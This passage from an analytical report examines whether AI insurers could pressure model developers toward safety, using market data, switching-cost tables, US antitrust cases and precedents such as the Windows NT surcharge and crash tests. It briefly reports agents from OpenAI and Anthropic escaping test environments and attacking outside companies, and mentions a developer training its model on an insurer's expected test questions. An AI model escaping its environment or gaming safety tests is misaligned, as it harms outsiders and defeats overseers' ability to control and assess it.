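Easy switching may add to concentration in this market, although high concentration often means that customers are stuck with their suppliers. If businesses can change models cheaply, they will all choose whichever is best at the moment. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, says that the strongest models win most of the spending and few companies can build one, but that no developer's lead is permanent.

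Market shares have changed fast enough to support his view. OpenAI had 50% of the market in 2023 and 27% two years later. Google tripled its share to 21% over the same period, then lost more than half of it in one year.

However, a falling share doesn't prove that customers left. Menlo says business spending on AI more than quadrupled in the year to September 2026. If spending on model access also grew fourfold, Google's sales of it rose by about 70% even though its share fell from 21% to 9%. The changes in share mainly show that new spending can go to any of the three, and are weaker evidence of whether a company will move an agent that already works.

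This competition helps customers get lower prices. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that customers have more bargaining power than OpenAI and Anthropic in contract negotiations, and that both companies offer discounts and rarely lock customers into high spending. The average price per million tokens on Ramp fell by 41% between March and September, partly because companies moved to cheaper models, and by another 21% in the month before Kharazian's November update. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, may push prices down further. Its share of Ramp's businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month.

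But a deployer's threat to leave works only if it has a better alternative. Suppose an insurer wants an independent audit of how developers test their updates. If Google agrees and Anthropic refuses, deployers can move to Google or use its offer to bargain with Anthropic. If all three developers refuse, a deployer can only run an open-weight model, go without AI or go without cover. The developers don't have to conspire to all refuse, because each may see that its rivals haven't offered an audit either. They already take the same position on accuracy, since none of the three promises business customers accurate output in its standard terms.

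### What it costs to change models

Many companies already pay more than one developer. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of very large companies were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% in a survey less than a year earlier. Kharazian (2026) reported in February that 16% of businesses on Ramp, which are mostly smaller, paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, double the share a year earlier.

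That overlap must have grown since. In October, 44.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, which adds up to 85.4%. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both, which is at least half of the businesses that paid for AI.

A company that pays for two models can't necessarily replace one with the other. Its engineers may use one and its sales team the other, without either team having tested the alternative. Wang and colleagues found that very large companies preferred OpenAI for customer support and Anthropic for writing software.

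Estimates of the cost of switching differ for a similar reason. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost "minimal", but it compares coding tools, whose users check the results and can try the other tool the same afternoon. Wang and colleagues say switching costs are rising, and that many of OpenAI's customers still use older models because those models work well enough. A company that changes the model behind a customer-service agent has to rewrite the agent's instructions and retest it on thousands of questions before customers see it.

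Developers also sell the software around the model, which keeps track of an agent's tasks and connects it to the company's other systems. A deployer that builds on this software may have to rebuild much of its agent to switch developers. In an August survey described in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 52 of the 75 companies that had OpenAI's agent software used it as their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's. The samples are small, but they suggest that customers of Anthropic, the leader in Menlo's figures, may find it easier to leave than OpenAI's customers do.

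Most deployers don't choose the model they use. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made in 2025. The retailer in the earlier examples would have to ask its vendor to switch, and the vendor might refuse to rebuild a product for one customer. If the vendor did switch, all 50 of its retailers would move at once. Some vendors already send each task to whichever model suits it, but a policy that covers only a named model might not cover tasks sent to other models.

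It is harder to tell whether companies switch models for safety reasons. In a 2024 Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), companies that had switched cited security and safety most often (46%, against 44% for price and 42% for performance). Respondents may have given the answer that sounded responsible, and many probably took "security" to mean protecting their own data.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. This was a rough test of how customers respond to such incidents. The share of Ramp's businesses paying each developer rose or held steady in August, September and October. Some customers may have used the models less without cancelling. Total spending on tokens hardly grew in August and September, but Ramp attributes that mainly to falling prices. The victims of the attacks were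 outsiders, so most customers had lost nothing.

### When an insurer's demand is worth acting on

Suppose a deployer spends $2 million a year on a developer's model and $100,000 on AI insurance. If the insurer adds a 15% surcharge because it considers the model risky, the deployer pays an extra $15,000 a year, or 0.75% of what it spends on the model.

If moving to another model would cost $300,000 in engineering and testing, spread over three years, switching costs the deployer $100,000 a year. The insurer would have to double the premium before switching paid for itself. A deployer that already had a second model running might need only $30,000 of extra testing, or $10,000 a year, and would save $5,000 a year by moving.

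Even that saving disappears if the second model costs 1% more, because 1% of the model bill is $20,000. The original developer could also keep the customer by cutting its price by 0.75%, without making the model safer. Kharazian's figures suggest that buyers would hardly notice such a cut, since a 21% fall in price would save this deployer $420,000 a year, 28 times the surcharge.

Being refused cover may not cost the deployer anything in an average year. If the insurer expected to keep a quarter of the $100,000 premium, it expected to pay $75,000 in claims. An uninsured deployer saves the premium and pays the claims itself, so on average it is $25,000 better off. But it loses protection against a rare, very large claim, such as one for $10 million. A company that could pay such a claim from its own funds might accept the refusal and keep the model.

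The result changes when the deployer's own customers ask for proof of insurance, for example, if customers who bring in $1 million of profit a year will not sign a contract without it.

| Situation | Yearly cost of keeping the model | Yearly cost of switching | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% surcharge | $15,000 | $100,000 | Keep it |
| 15% surcharge, second model already running | $15,000 | $10,000 | Switch, if the price is the same |
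| Cover refused, nobody asks for proof | Saves $25,000 on average, but risks a large loss | $100,000 | Keep it, if the company can bear the loss |
| Cover refused, customers demand proof | $975,000 | $100,000 | Switch |

In the last case, staying would cost the deployer nearly ten times as much as switching. Trout and colleagues were right to emphasise access to contracts, since a demand for proof of cover can get a company to switch even if it would ignore a surcharge.

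The deployer can also change insurers, which is cheaper than any option in the table. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market in which insurers disagree about AI cover and no clear standard exists. A broker may therefore find another insurer that covers the same model, or one that never asks which model the deployer uses. A general request for "proof of insurance" might not mention AI, and an ordinary liability certificate would then satisfy it.

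### A small vendor and a bank

An insurer could make the vendor that supplies the 50 retailers do almost anything short of closing the business, because the vendor depends heavily on insurance. Each retailer pays it $90,000 a year, so if ten of them demand proof of cover, the vendor risks losing $900,000, a fifth of its revenue. It also can't afford to go uninsured, because one bad update could leave it owing everything it earns in a year.

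The vendor can move to another developer, but it would struggle to persuade Anthropic to change how it tests updates. In the earlier example, the vendor pays Anthropic $1 million a year. Big Technology reports that Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year by June 2026, up from 1,500 six months earlier.

A bank that spends $50 million a year on models can employ people to test several of them, negotiate its own contract and, in Europe, insist on the inspection rights that the law gives it. A developer would listen to such a customer. But the bank can also absorb a $10 million loss, so its insurer has less power over it than over the vendor. If the bank presses the developer about safety, its regulators and risk managers will probably be the reason.

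So insurers can put the most pressure on small companies, whose demands developers have the least reason to meet. The most likely exceptions are application vendors that have grown very large. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) cites a Reuters report that two unnamed customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. It speculates that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A company like Cursor sells to businesses that might well demand proof of insurance, and the developer supplying its model would risk too much revenue by ignoring it. Insurers would have less influence over GitHub because it belongs to Microsoft, which can bear its own losses.

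Spending is concentrated well beyond those two. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from companies on Ramp, and most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. An insurer that covered many such companies could reach much of a developer's revenue through a few hundred policies, far fewer than it would need if it covered only shops and clinics.

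Other deployers would have to leave in large numbers to noticeably reduce a developer's sales. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together take in $122.7 billion a year from businesses, or about $41 billion each on average. A developer of that size would lose 1% of its business sales if about 200 deployers, each spending $2 million a year, left at once. They are unlikely to do so unless somebody organises them.

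### Standards, reinsurers and large buyers

If most insurers required the same test before covering an AI agent, deployers would put joint pressure on developers without having to coordinate. They could no longer avoid the test by changing insurers, and a developer whose model failed would hear the same complaint from all the deployers using it. US insurers already rely heavily on ISO's standard wording, as Jones Day notes, so a condition in an ISO form could spread quickly. ISO's existing AI exclusions apply to all models alike, so they don't encourage deployers to choose a safer one. Verisk told the Wall Street Journal that it was considering more optional exclusions, including one for AI agents. An agent exclusion wouldn't encourage safer choices either unless it made an exception for tested models.

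Besides minimum controls from reinsurers, Trout and colleagues propose that insurers share records of incidents and that industry bodies write common application forms and a schedule for rating AI agents. Each step is more useful when the others are in place, so nobody gains much by going first. An insurer that pays to build an incident database also helps competitors that contributed nothing.

A market authority can sometimes solve this problem with an order. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 led to claims on policies that had never mentioned cyberattacks, Lloyd's required its insurers to state in their property reinsurance business whether they covered such losses. Leung and colleagues say the rule applied to all of that business by 2020. Trout and colleagues suggest that Lloyd's or the British insurance regulator set a similar deadline for AI. Insurers would then have to decide whether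 to cover AI losses, but they could comply by excluding all of them.

Large buyers, such as a retail chain or a government, could require a test of the underlying model in their purchasing rules without an insurer's help. The buyers with the most bargaining power would then set the terms, although they would probably ask for protection against their own losses first.

### What US insurers may agree on

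Insurers in the United States have more freedom than most companies to make agreements with their competitors. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it, though Congress removed most of this protection from health insurers in 2021. The exemption helps competing insurers pool claims data and use the same policy wording. It does not protect agreements to boycott, coerce or intimidate.

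The Supreme Court distinguished a boycott from an agreement on terms in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), a case about the same ISO liability form that now has optional AI exclusions. Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused four large insurers of working with reinsurers to make other insurers accept narrower cover, especially for pollution and for claims that arrived years after the policy ended. The majority held that companies engage in a boycott when they refuse unrelated business to win the terms they want, but not when they merely agree on the terms they will offer and refuse to sell on others.

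Justice Antonin Scalia illustrated this with Captain Boycott, the English land agent in Ireland for whom the practice is named. If his tenants had jointly refused to renew their leases until he lowered the rent, they would only have been bargaining over the leases. Their action was a boycott because they also refused to have any other dealings with him. The Court allowed some of the claims to proceed because reinsurers had allegedly threatened to withhold reinsurance for risks unrelated to the disputed terms. It also held that London reinsurers could be sued in the United States over their part in the plan.

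On this reasoning, US insurers could probably agree to sell AI cover only for agents whose models had passed a particular test, as long as state regulators supervised the policies. The test would be a term of the cover itself. Reinsurers could probably agree on the same condition for backing AI policies. But if they jointly refused to reinsure an insurer's hurricane policies until it adopted the test, they would be withholding unrelated business to pressure the insurer, much as the London reinsurers allegedly did.

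A plan aimed at a single developer would be riskier. Suppose insurers agreed to refuse AI cover to all of Anthropic's customers until Anthropic accepted an audit. The insurers could call this a term of the customers' policies, but Anthropic could reply that it wasn't a party to those policies and that the insurers were using its customers to coerce it. A court might accept either argument, so cautious insurers would write a test that applied to every developer.

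Insurers' agreements with companies outside insurance have less protection from antitrust law. In *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that an insurer's price agreements with pharmacies were not the business of insurance, even though they lowered the cost of claims. An agreement between insurers and developers about audits or data might fall outside the antitrust exemption for the same reason. A court could then examine whether the agreement harmed competition, though it would not automatically be illegal.

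Courts can also examine how a group writes its standards. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a maker of steel electrical conduit had recruited people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer was not immune from antitrust liability. A developer that filled a standards committee with its own supporters to fail a rival's model would risk the same liability.

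Deployers have no exemption from antitrust law. If ten banks agreed to stop buying a developer's model until the developer raised its liability cap, ordinary antitrust law would apply to them as competitors jointly refusing to deal with a supplier. They could more safely publish a common list of questions for developers and let each bank decide on its own what to do about the answers.

### Marsh's letter

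So far the most visible pressure in this market has come from a broker, Marsh, and has been directed at insurers. Brokers help businesses choose policies and negotiate with insurers for them. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He said it would cause more uncertainty and disputes, and that Marsh would steer its clients away from insurers that imposed AI exclusions and recommend others. According to Hindustan Times, he also acknowledged that AI agents create some new risks, which brokers, insurers and clients would have to manage together.

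Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, was more conciliatory later that month. Saini reports that Doyle told investors Marsh was "not trying to poke insurers" and wanted to discuss how AI risks build up across many policies. He pointed out that there had been very few claims so far.

The letter shows how little freedom a single insurer has. An insurer that excludes AI may lose clients to whom it also wants to sell property, cyber and other policies. It might also lose them if it demanded an audit of the developer, although Marsh objected only to exclusions, not to conditions of this kind. Marsh needs no antitrust exemption to steer its clients, because it decides by itself what to advise them. Insurers have another reason to avoid a quarrel with the AI industry, whose data centres Aon has called "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity".

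If Marsh succeeds, insurers will keep paying for AI losses under ordinary policies, which gives them more reason to care about the models their clients use than an exclusion would. But it may also make the risk from each model harder to price. Studer argues that many AI risks are existing risks in a new form, and that nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. If that is right, insurers would struggle to tell which developer's model they should charge more for.

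## What happened when users' insurers pressed other dominant manufacturers

In 2001 a small insurance firm in Michigan charged customers more if they used a Microsoft product. No insurer has publicly done the same with a particular developer's AI models. Insurers have also pressed the makers of electrical goods and cars, whose customers they insure. Several of these manufacturers changed their products, though insurers were rarely the only ones asking them to.

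### Schneier's prediction and the Windows surcharge

Two months before the surcharge became news, Schneier imagined in *Insurance and the Computer Industry* a finance chief who learns that the company's premium would halve if it replaced Windows with a secure version of Linux, a free rival. He predicted that enough companies would switch for Microsoft and other careless manufacturers to lose sales. Buyers would then pay for security because it saved them money.

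J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers tried a similar approach with users of Microsoft software. The firm had eight employees and had sold insurance against hacking since 1998, backed by syndicates at Lloyd's. eWeek's *Insurer Considers Microsoft NT High-Risk* (2001) reported that it now charged 5% to 15% more to customers who ran their internet operations on Windows NT, Microsoft's system for business servers. LinuxSecurity's *25% Insurance Premium Increase For Windows NT Users Due To Security Flaws* reported a 25% increase, but eWeek's later articles still gave a maximum of 15%.

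The firm's evidence came from 400 security assessments of small and midsize businesses over three years. Windows NT customers had more downtime from hacking, but John Wurzler, the founder, attributed much of this to staffing. More than a third of Windows administrators might leave in a year, and those who remained often failed to install Microsoft's patches, more than 50 of which had come out since June 1998. Administrators of open-source systems tended to be better trained and to stay longer. The surcharge therefore partly reflected poor administration of Windows systems.

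The surcharge was also small. A policy cost about $4,000 a year for each $1 million of cover, so the surcharge came to between $200 and $600. Few businesses would rebuild their servers to save that. Wurzler said the higher price wasn't driving away customers, about half of whom used NT, which suggests that the surcharge was too small to change much.

The surcharge applied to NT but not to the newer Windows 2000, according to eWeek's *Wurzlers Actions Speak a Lot Louder Than Microsofts Words*. Wurzler then added another surcharge of up to 15% for Microsoft's web server software, Internet Information Server (IIS), but offered lower rates to customers who could show that their administrators followed good practice, according to eWeek's *Insurer* (2001). Customers could therefore save money by buying the newer version or training their staff, and Microsoft would keep the sale.

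Larger firms declined to follow Wurzler. AIG said it would not raise its rates for NT, though it did offer up to 10% off to customers who installed a new security device from a company called Invicta. Its decision on NT mattered more than anything Wurzler did, because AIG had about 70% of the cyber insurance market by the figures in Böhme's *Cyber-Insurance Revisited* (2005). Aon declined too. Kevin Kalinich, the Aon broker who now warns about correlated AI losses, said then that NT was "just one factor" and that a customer might make up for it with firewalls.

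Wurzler's surcharge soon looked sensible. In July 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, spread through IIS and caused an estimated $2 billion in damage. Even so, Emily Freeman of the broker Marsh said no actuarial tables yet justified different rates for different systems. After a second worm, Nimda, the research firm Gartner told companies hit by both worms to abandon IIS immediately. eWeek's *Insurance Rates Rising* (2001) still listed Wurzler's surcharge that October, but by then one cyber insurance underwriter was raising its prices by 20% or more for all customers. It is unclear how long Wurzler kept the surcharge.

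### What made Microsoft change

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that security and reliability, which he called Trustworthy Computing, were now the company's top priority. More than 8,500 engineers stopped other work for two months to look for flaws in Windows. *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reported that the effort had cost over $100 million by July. The cost reached $200 million within a year.

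Schneier had hoped that insurers would bring about this kind of change, but accounts of the decision give other causes. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* credits Code Red, Nimda and an earlier virus, "I Love You". Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) also names Code Red as the incentive. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard, a security specialist at the company, recalls spending two hours in December 2001 explaining software flaws to Gates and giving him a book on writing secure code, which Gates read over the weekend. A colleague, Craig Mundie, then proposed the wider programme.

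Customers' complaints mattered too. An analyst quoted in Swoyer (2002), *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, said customers had complained loudly for quite some time and was surprised that Microsoft was only then listening. Gates warned in the memo, quoted in Computerworld's *Gates pushed change in security culture at Microsoft*, that without better security people would not be willing or able to use the company's other work. He feared losing business, as Schneier had said Microsoft should, but the worms were enough to cause that fear.

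The cyber insurance business was too small to have made Microsoft repair Windows. Premiums for all cyber insurance in 2002 totaled between $60 million and $120 million, according to Böhme. Even if every insurer had copied Wurzler and every policyholder had used Windows, a 15% surcharge would have cost Microsoft's customers at most $18 million a year in total. Microsoft spent more than five times that on the repair in about six months.

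Schneier soon put more weight on the law, arguing in *Should Vendors be Liable for Their Software's Security Flaws?* (April 2002) that software companies would improve security only if they had to pay for the harm their flaws caused. He expected insurers to then charge according to the level of security. That order matters for AI because developers' standard contracts leave nearly all losses with customers, much as software licences did.

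### Why a dominant product costs more to insure

Wurzler charged Windows users more because he thought they had more accidents. In Böhme's model, an insurer has a reason to charge them more even if they have no more accidents than other users.

Suppose an insurer has n customers who use the same system, and each has a probability p of suffering a loss in a year. The insurer expects np losses. It also needs safety capital, enough to pay for c further losses in a bad year, so that the probability of running out of money stays below some small limit ε:

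P(L > np + c) ≤ ε

L is the actual number of losses. The insurer has to pay for this safety capital and adds the cost to everybody's premium.

If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a one-in-ten chance of loss, it expects 1,000 losses. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is only 30, so the insurer needs only a modest reserve. But if a single worm can hit many customers, their losses are correlated. A correlation of just 0.1 between any two customers raises the standard deviation to about 950, and the insurer must be able to cover a year with several times the usual number of claims.

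Böhme compared a dominant system with a smaller alternative, giving each user of either system the same one-in-ten chance of loss. He assumed that losses among the alternative's users were independent, because viruses written for the dominant system wouldn't spread among them. But an insurer with only a handful of these customers couldn't rely on averages, so he calculated how many it had to insure before their premium fell below that of the dominant system's users.

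| Correlation between losses on the dominant system | Customers the insurer needs on the alternative |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 80 |
| 0.20 | 22 |

A new system has to attract these customers before it benefits from a lower premium, so Böhme describes the minimum as a barrier to entry. He also asks whether cheaper insurance could outweigh the forces that made one system dominant. People want the system that others use, software companies write programs for it first, and another copy costs almost nothing to make.

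A manufacturer can't remove all of this charge by preventing ordinary faults, but it could reduce the correlation by sending updates to a few customers at a time, so that a bad update does less damage before somebody notices.

In Böhme's model, insurers might also stop selling cover, rather than adjust its price, when losses are rare and even slightly correlated. In one example, moderately cautious customers would still buy insurance against a loss with a one-in-five chance when the correlation was as high as 0.73. For a loss with a one-in-a-hundred chance, they would buy it only up to a correlation of 0.04, because the charge for correlation quickly grew much larger than their expected loss. A severe fault in a widely used AI model is probably closer to the rarer loss.

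Böhme listed several limitations. He held p constant, although a system's popularity might change how often attackers target it. Insurers might also find it cheaper to monitor customers who all use one system, which would favour the market leader. He chose his measure of correlation for convenience and considered it unrealistic.

*Should Cyber-Insurance Providers Invest in Software Security?* (Laszka and Grossklags, 2015) considers a different response to the same problem, in which the insurer helps make the shared software safer. An insurer could pay researchers to look for flaws in an open-weight AI model without anyone's permission, but for a closed model it would need the developer's help, at least to fix any flaws the researchers found.

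### Cyber insurers after Wurzler

A few early cyber insurers looked further up the supply chain than most AI underwriters do now. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) describes how Hiscox checked the security of both its customers and their internet service providers before agreeing to insure the customers. AIG cut premiums by 25% for customers whose security an outside body had audited and certified. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of every premium dollar on helping customers avoid losses.

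By 2005, however, insurers seldom demanded a security assessment, as PropertyCasualty360's *Cyber Coverage Potential Boundless* (2005) reported. More insurers had entered the market and were competing by offering easy terms, as Schwarcz and Wolff describe. Cyber insurance was also very profitable without inspections. Woods and Wolff cite Aon's finding that in 2018 the median US cyber insurer spent 35% of its premiums on claims, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance generally.

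In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore compared Schneier's prediction with what insurers did. They interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's market and reviewed other research. One study they reviewed found that 45% of the pricing formulas insurers filed with US regulators did not account for security. An underwriter told them that a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on, so some insurers could not have charged a company more for using a particular supplier.

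Insurers did offer discounts, but most security measures cost far more than they saved in premiums. Woods and Moore compare insurers who reward measures already in place to cinemas that sell cheap student tickets, since nobody goes to university to get the discount. Schneier recommended their paper in *On Cybersecurity Insurance* and quoted its conclusion that insurance was so far a weak way to govern security.

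Payment card companies have had more success with their demands. They jointly wrote a single security standard, and a shop that fails to meet it can lose the right to take cards. Woods and Moore thought competition law would probably stop insurers from doing the same, though US insurers' antitrust exemption may leave them more room to cooperate.

Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that heavy ransomware losses stopped insurers from competing to have the lowest standards. Insurers then began scanning customers' networks. The scans also showed which products each customer used, so insurers could match products to claims. Coalition, a cyber insurer, reported that in 2023 its policyholders with a particular type of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as those without one. At-Bay, another cyber insurer, found much higher rates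 of ransomware among customers who ran their own remote-access equipment from Cisco or Citrix.

These data are much better than Wurzler's, but they raise the same doubt about causes. A company that leaves an old firewall exposed may neglect other things too. Insurers can deal with most of the danger by telling the customer to update the device or disconnect it from the internet. If they also charge more, the customer usually sees one total price, with no separate charge attributed to Cisco.

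Manufacturers of such equipment have made changes, but these are hard to attribute to insurers. In 2025 Fortinet removed a frequently attacked method of remote access from new versions of its firewall software, but years of break-ins had already given it a strong reason to do so.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. The outage is the closest precedent so far for a bad AI model update that hits thousands of retailers at once.

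Insurers paid for only a small part of the damage. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the largest US companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of it. Many cyber policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours. Some companies had recovered by then, and others had policy limits far below their losses.

CrowdStrike's contracts protected it too. Delta Air Lines said the outage had cost it $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited any liability to less than $10 million. Delta sued for gross negligence, among other things, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of the case to proceed.

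CrowdStrike changed how it released updates within weeks of its July 2024 outage. It tested them more thoroughly, sent them to small groups of computers first, and gave customers more control over when to install them. An insurer worried about AI models would want these precautions from a developer. But CrowdStrike also faced angry customers, a falling share price and questions from Congress, so it had enough reason to change without pressure from insurers. It kept about 97% of its subscription business in the following months, which suggests that few customers had to leave.

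The outage did not lead to a general rise in the price of insurance. According to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), total US cyber premiums fell by 7% in 2024, to about $9.14 billion, the first fall on record. The total depends on how much cover companies bought as well as on its price, but the fall does not suggest that insurers had become confident enough to make unpopular demands.

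Insurers that write about shared technology tend to advise their customers rather than press the providers. AXA XL's *The rising risk of digital monocultures* recommends that companies divide their systems between several cloud providers and plan for failures, which they can do without any provider changing anything. It also suggests that the federal government back insurance pools for the worst cases.

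### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers had more success with electrical goods, where they wrote conditions into policies and also paid for a testing laboratory. Electric lighting was new in the 1890s, and fire insurers had to pay when bad wiring burned down buildings. William Henry Merrill, an engineer who had come to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair, opened the laboratory there in 1894. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

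The demand was easy for manufacturers to understand. A manufacturer sent a switch or cable to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), paid for the test and, if the product passed, could put UL's name on it. Inspectors then visited the factory to check that later products matched the sample. Building owners didn't need to know anything about electricity, because the label was visible and an insurance inspector would look for it.

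Manufacturers came to treat the label as a requirement of doing business. There were many of them, so a builder whose insurer objected to one company's switches could easily buy another's. A better switch also cost little compared with the building that a faulty one might set on fire.

Local governments strengthened the insurers' position. The first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897, and as cities adopted it, their inspectors began to reject equipment that no laboratory had approved. US workplace rules now require such approval for much electrical equipment, whether or not the employer's insurer does. Schneier similarly wrote in 2001 that hotels install sprinklers because both building codes and insurance policies require them.

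The number of fires UL prevented is hard to measure because wiring methods, fire brigades and building materials improved over the same period. But UL could test directly whether a product worked. One of its first published standards, in 1903, was for fire doors. Woods and Moore contrast fire doors, which demonstrably reduce losses, with computer security products, whose sellers have not been able to prove the same.

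### Crash tests

Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 and later added a sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which publishes insurance losses for each make and model. In 1995 the IIHS began crashing part of the front of new cars into a barrier at 40 miles per hour and rating the results from good to poor.

Manufacturers redesigned their cars, and within about fifteen years nearly every new model earned the top rating. The IIHS has found that drivers of cars rated good in this test were 46% less likely to die in a head-on collision than drivers of cars rated poor. Insurers have promoted few other safety measures with such clear results.

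A later crash test shows how manufacturers respond when they know exactly what will be measured. In 2012 the IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, all from more expensive brands, only three performed acceptably. Manufacturers strengthened their designs, but when the IIHS crashed the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that protected drivers well, only one protected passengers equally well. The IIHS began to rate the passenger side too, and manufacturers then improved it. An AI developer could similarly train its model on the questions it expected an insurer's test to include.

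Premiums probably played little part in this, since a buyer choosing between two family cars might save only a few dollars a month by picking the safer one. The pressure came from buyers and journalists. Insurers paid for the ratings, which appeared in newspapers, on television and in advertisements for the cars that scored well.

Manufacturers also faced pressure from the government, which had set minimum safety standards since the 1960s and published its own crash ratings since the late 1970s, and from injured people, who could sue. The IIHS sometimes worked with regulators, and in 2016 they persuaded 20 manufacturers to promise that by September 2022 nearly all new cars would brake automatically before a collision. The institute has found that such systems prevent about half of rear-end crashes.

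### Cars that insurers refused to cover

Hyundai and Kia cars are the clearest recent case of insurers refusing to cover a product. For years the two companies, which belong to the same group, sold many cars in the United States without an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. In the 2015 model year, immobilisers were standard on 26% of their models, compared with 96% of other manufacturers'. In 2022, videos on social media showed how to start the cars with a USB cable, and thefts rose sharply.

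In January 2023 news came out that State Farm and Progressive, two of the largest US car insurers, had stopped selling new policies for some of these models in some places. The following month Hyundai and Kia began offering owners of about eight million cars free software that keeps the engine from starting unless the key is in the ignition. The Highway Loss Data Institute later found that cars with the software had 53% fewer theft claims than similar cars without it.

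Insurers had less influence than the timing suggests. Writing and testing software for eight million cars takes more than a month, so the work must have begun before the refusals became public. The companies had also made immobilisers standard on new cars from November 2021. By February 2023 they faced lawsuits from owners and from cities whose police were pursuing stolen Kias, and US safety officials had linked the thefts to eight deaths. That May, the companies agreed to a settlement with owners worth about $200 million.

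Many insurers also sued Hyundai and Kia through subrogation, an option that AI insurers mostly lack. They sought more than $1 billion that they said they had paid to owners, and a judge let the case go ahead. No contract between owner and manufacturer capped their claims at a year's fees.

A law requiring immobilisers would have been the easiest way to prevent the thefts. Canada had required them on new cars since 2007, so Hyundai and Kia fitted them there but left them out of many cars sold in the United States.

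In Britain, insurers became wary of Range Rovers, which thieves stole by imitating or relaying the signal from the electronic key. By 2023 some owners, particularly in London, could find no insurer to cover them, or received quotes of many thousands of pounds. British law forbids driving without insurance, so an owner refused by every insurer could not have legally driven the car. Second-hand prices also fell.

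Jaguar Land Rover spent more than £10 million on better security for older cars, and in October 2023 it began to arrange insurance for owners itself. By its own account, thieves have taken very few of its newest models, though police action against organised gangs may also have helped. Insurers seem to have had more influence here than in most of the other cases, because their refusal to cover the cars threatened sales directly. But the insurance the company arranged also let buyers get around that refusal, and it did not make the cars harder to steal.

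### Which of these conditions AI shares

The cases differ in how easily customers could buy elsewhere, how much insurers knew about each product, and how much the manufacturer had to spend to satisfy the insurers.

| Case | Choice of supplier | Insurers' evidence about the product | What the buyer noticed | Was insurance compulsory? | What the fix required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 2001 | One dominant system, with free rivals | 400 assessments by one small firm | $200 to $600 a year per $1 million of cover | No | Over $100 million in the first months |
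| Electrical goods | Many manufacturers | Laboratory tests | A label | No, though lenders often wanted fire cover | A better component |
| Crash tests | Several large rivals | Repeatable tests and claims for every model | A published rating | Yes, for harm to others | A redesigned car body |
| Hyundai and Kia | Several large rivals | Theft claims for every model | A refusal or a high quote | Yes, but not for theft | Software for existing cars, a standard device in new ones |
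| Range Rover | Several luxury rivals | Theft claims for every model | A refusal or a very high quote | Yes, for harm to others | Better electronic security |
| AI models | Three developers with most of the market | No published claims by model | Usually nothing about the model | Generally no | Depends on the fault |

AI resembles the Windows case most closely. A few suppliers dominate, insurers have little evidence, and the premium is small compared with the cost of changing systems. But market concentration alone doesn't explain why Wurzler failed, since half his customers already used something other than Windows. Companies that use AI may also find it easier to switch than Windows users did, because many already pay two developers.

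The gap in evidence is probably the hardest to close. Every car policy identifies the make and model, so insurers can compare claims for millions of cars that stay much the same for years. An AI policy may not name the underlying model, and the developer may replace that model before the first year's claims are in. Testing might get around this, since UL and the IIHS could both test a product and judge it before many people had made claims. Insurers jointly paid for those tests and applied them to the manufacturer's product, whereas AIUC tests only the vendor's finished agent.

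A car buyer can ask for an insurance quote before choosing a car, but a retailer that gets its AI from a vendor would pay any surcharge on a model the vendor chose. A public rating for models, like the IIHS ratings for cars, would also influence vendors and companies without AI insurance.

The British refusals were effective in large part because insurance was compulsory, but no general rule requires deployers to insure against AI losses. The Institute for Law & AI favours an insurance mandate for developers, which would not apply to their customers.

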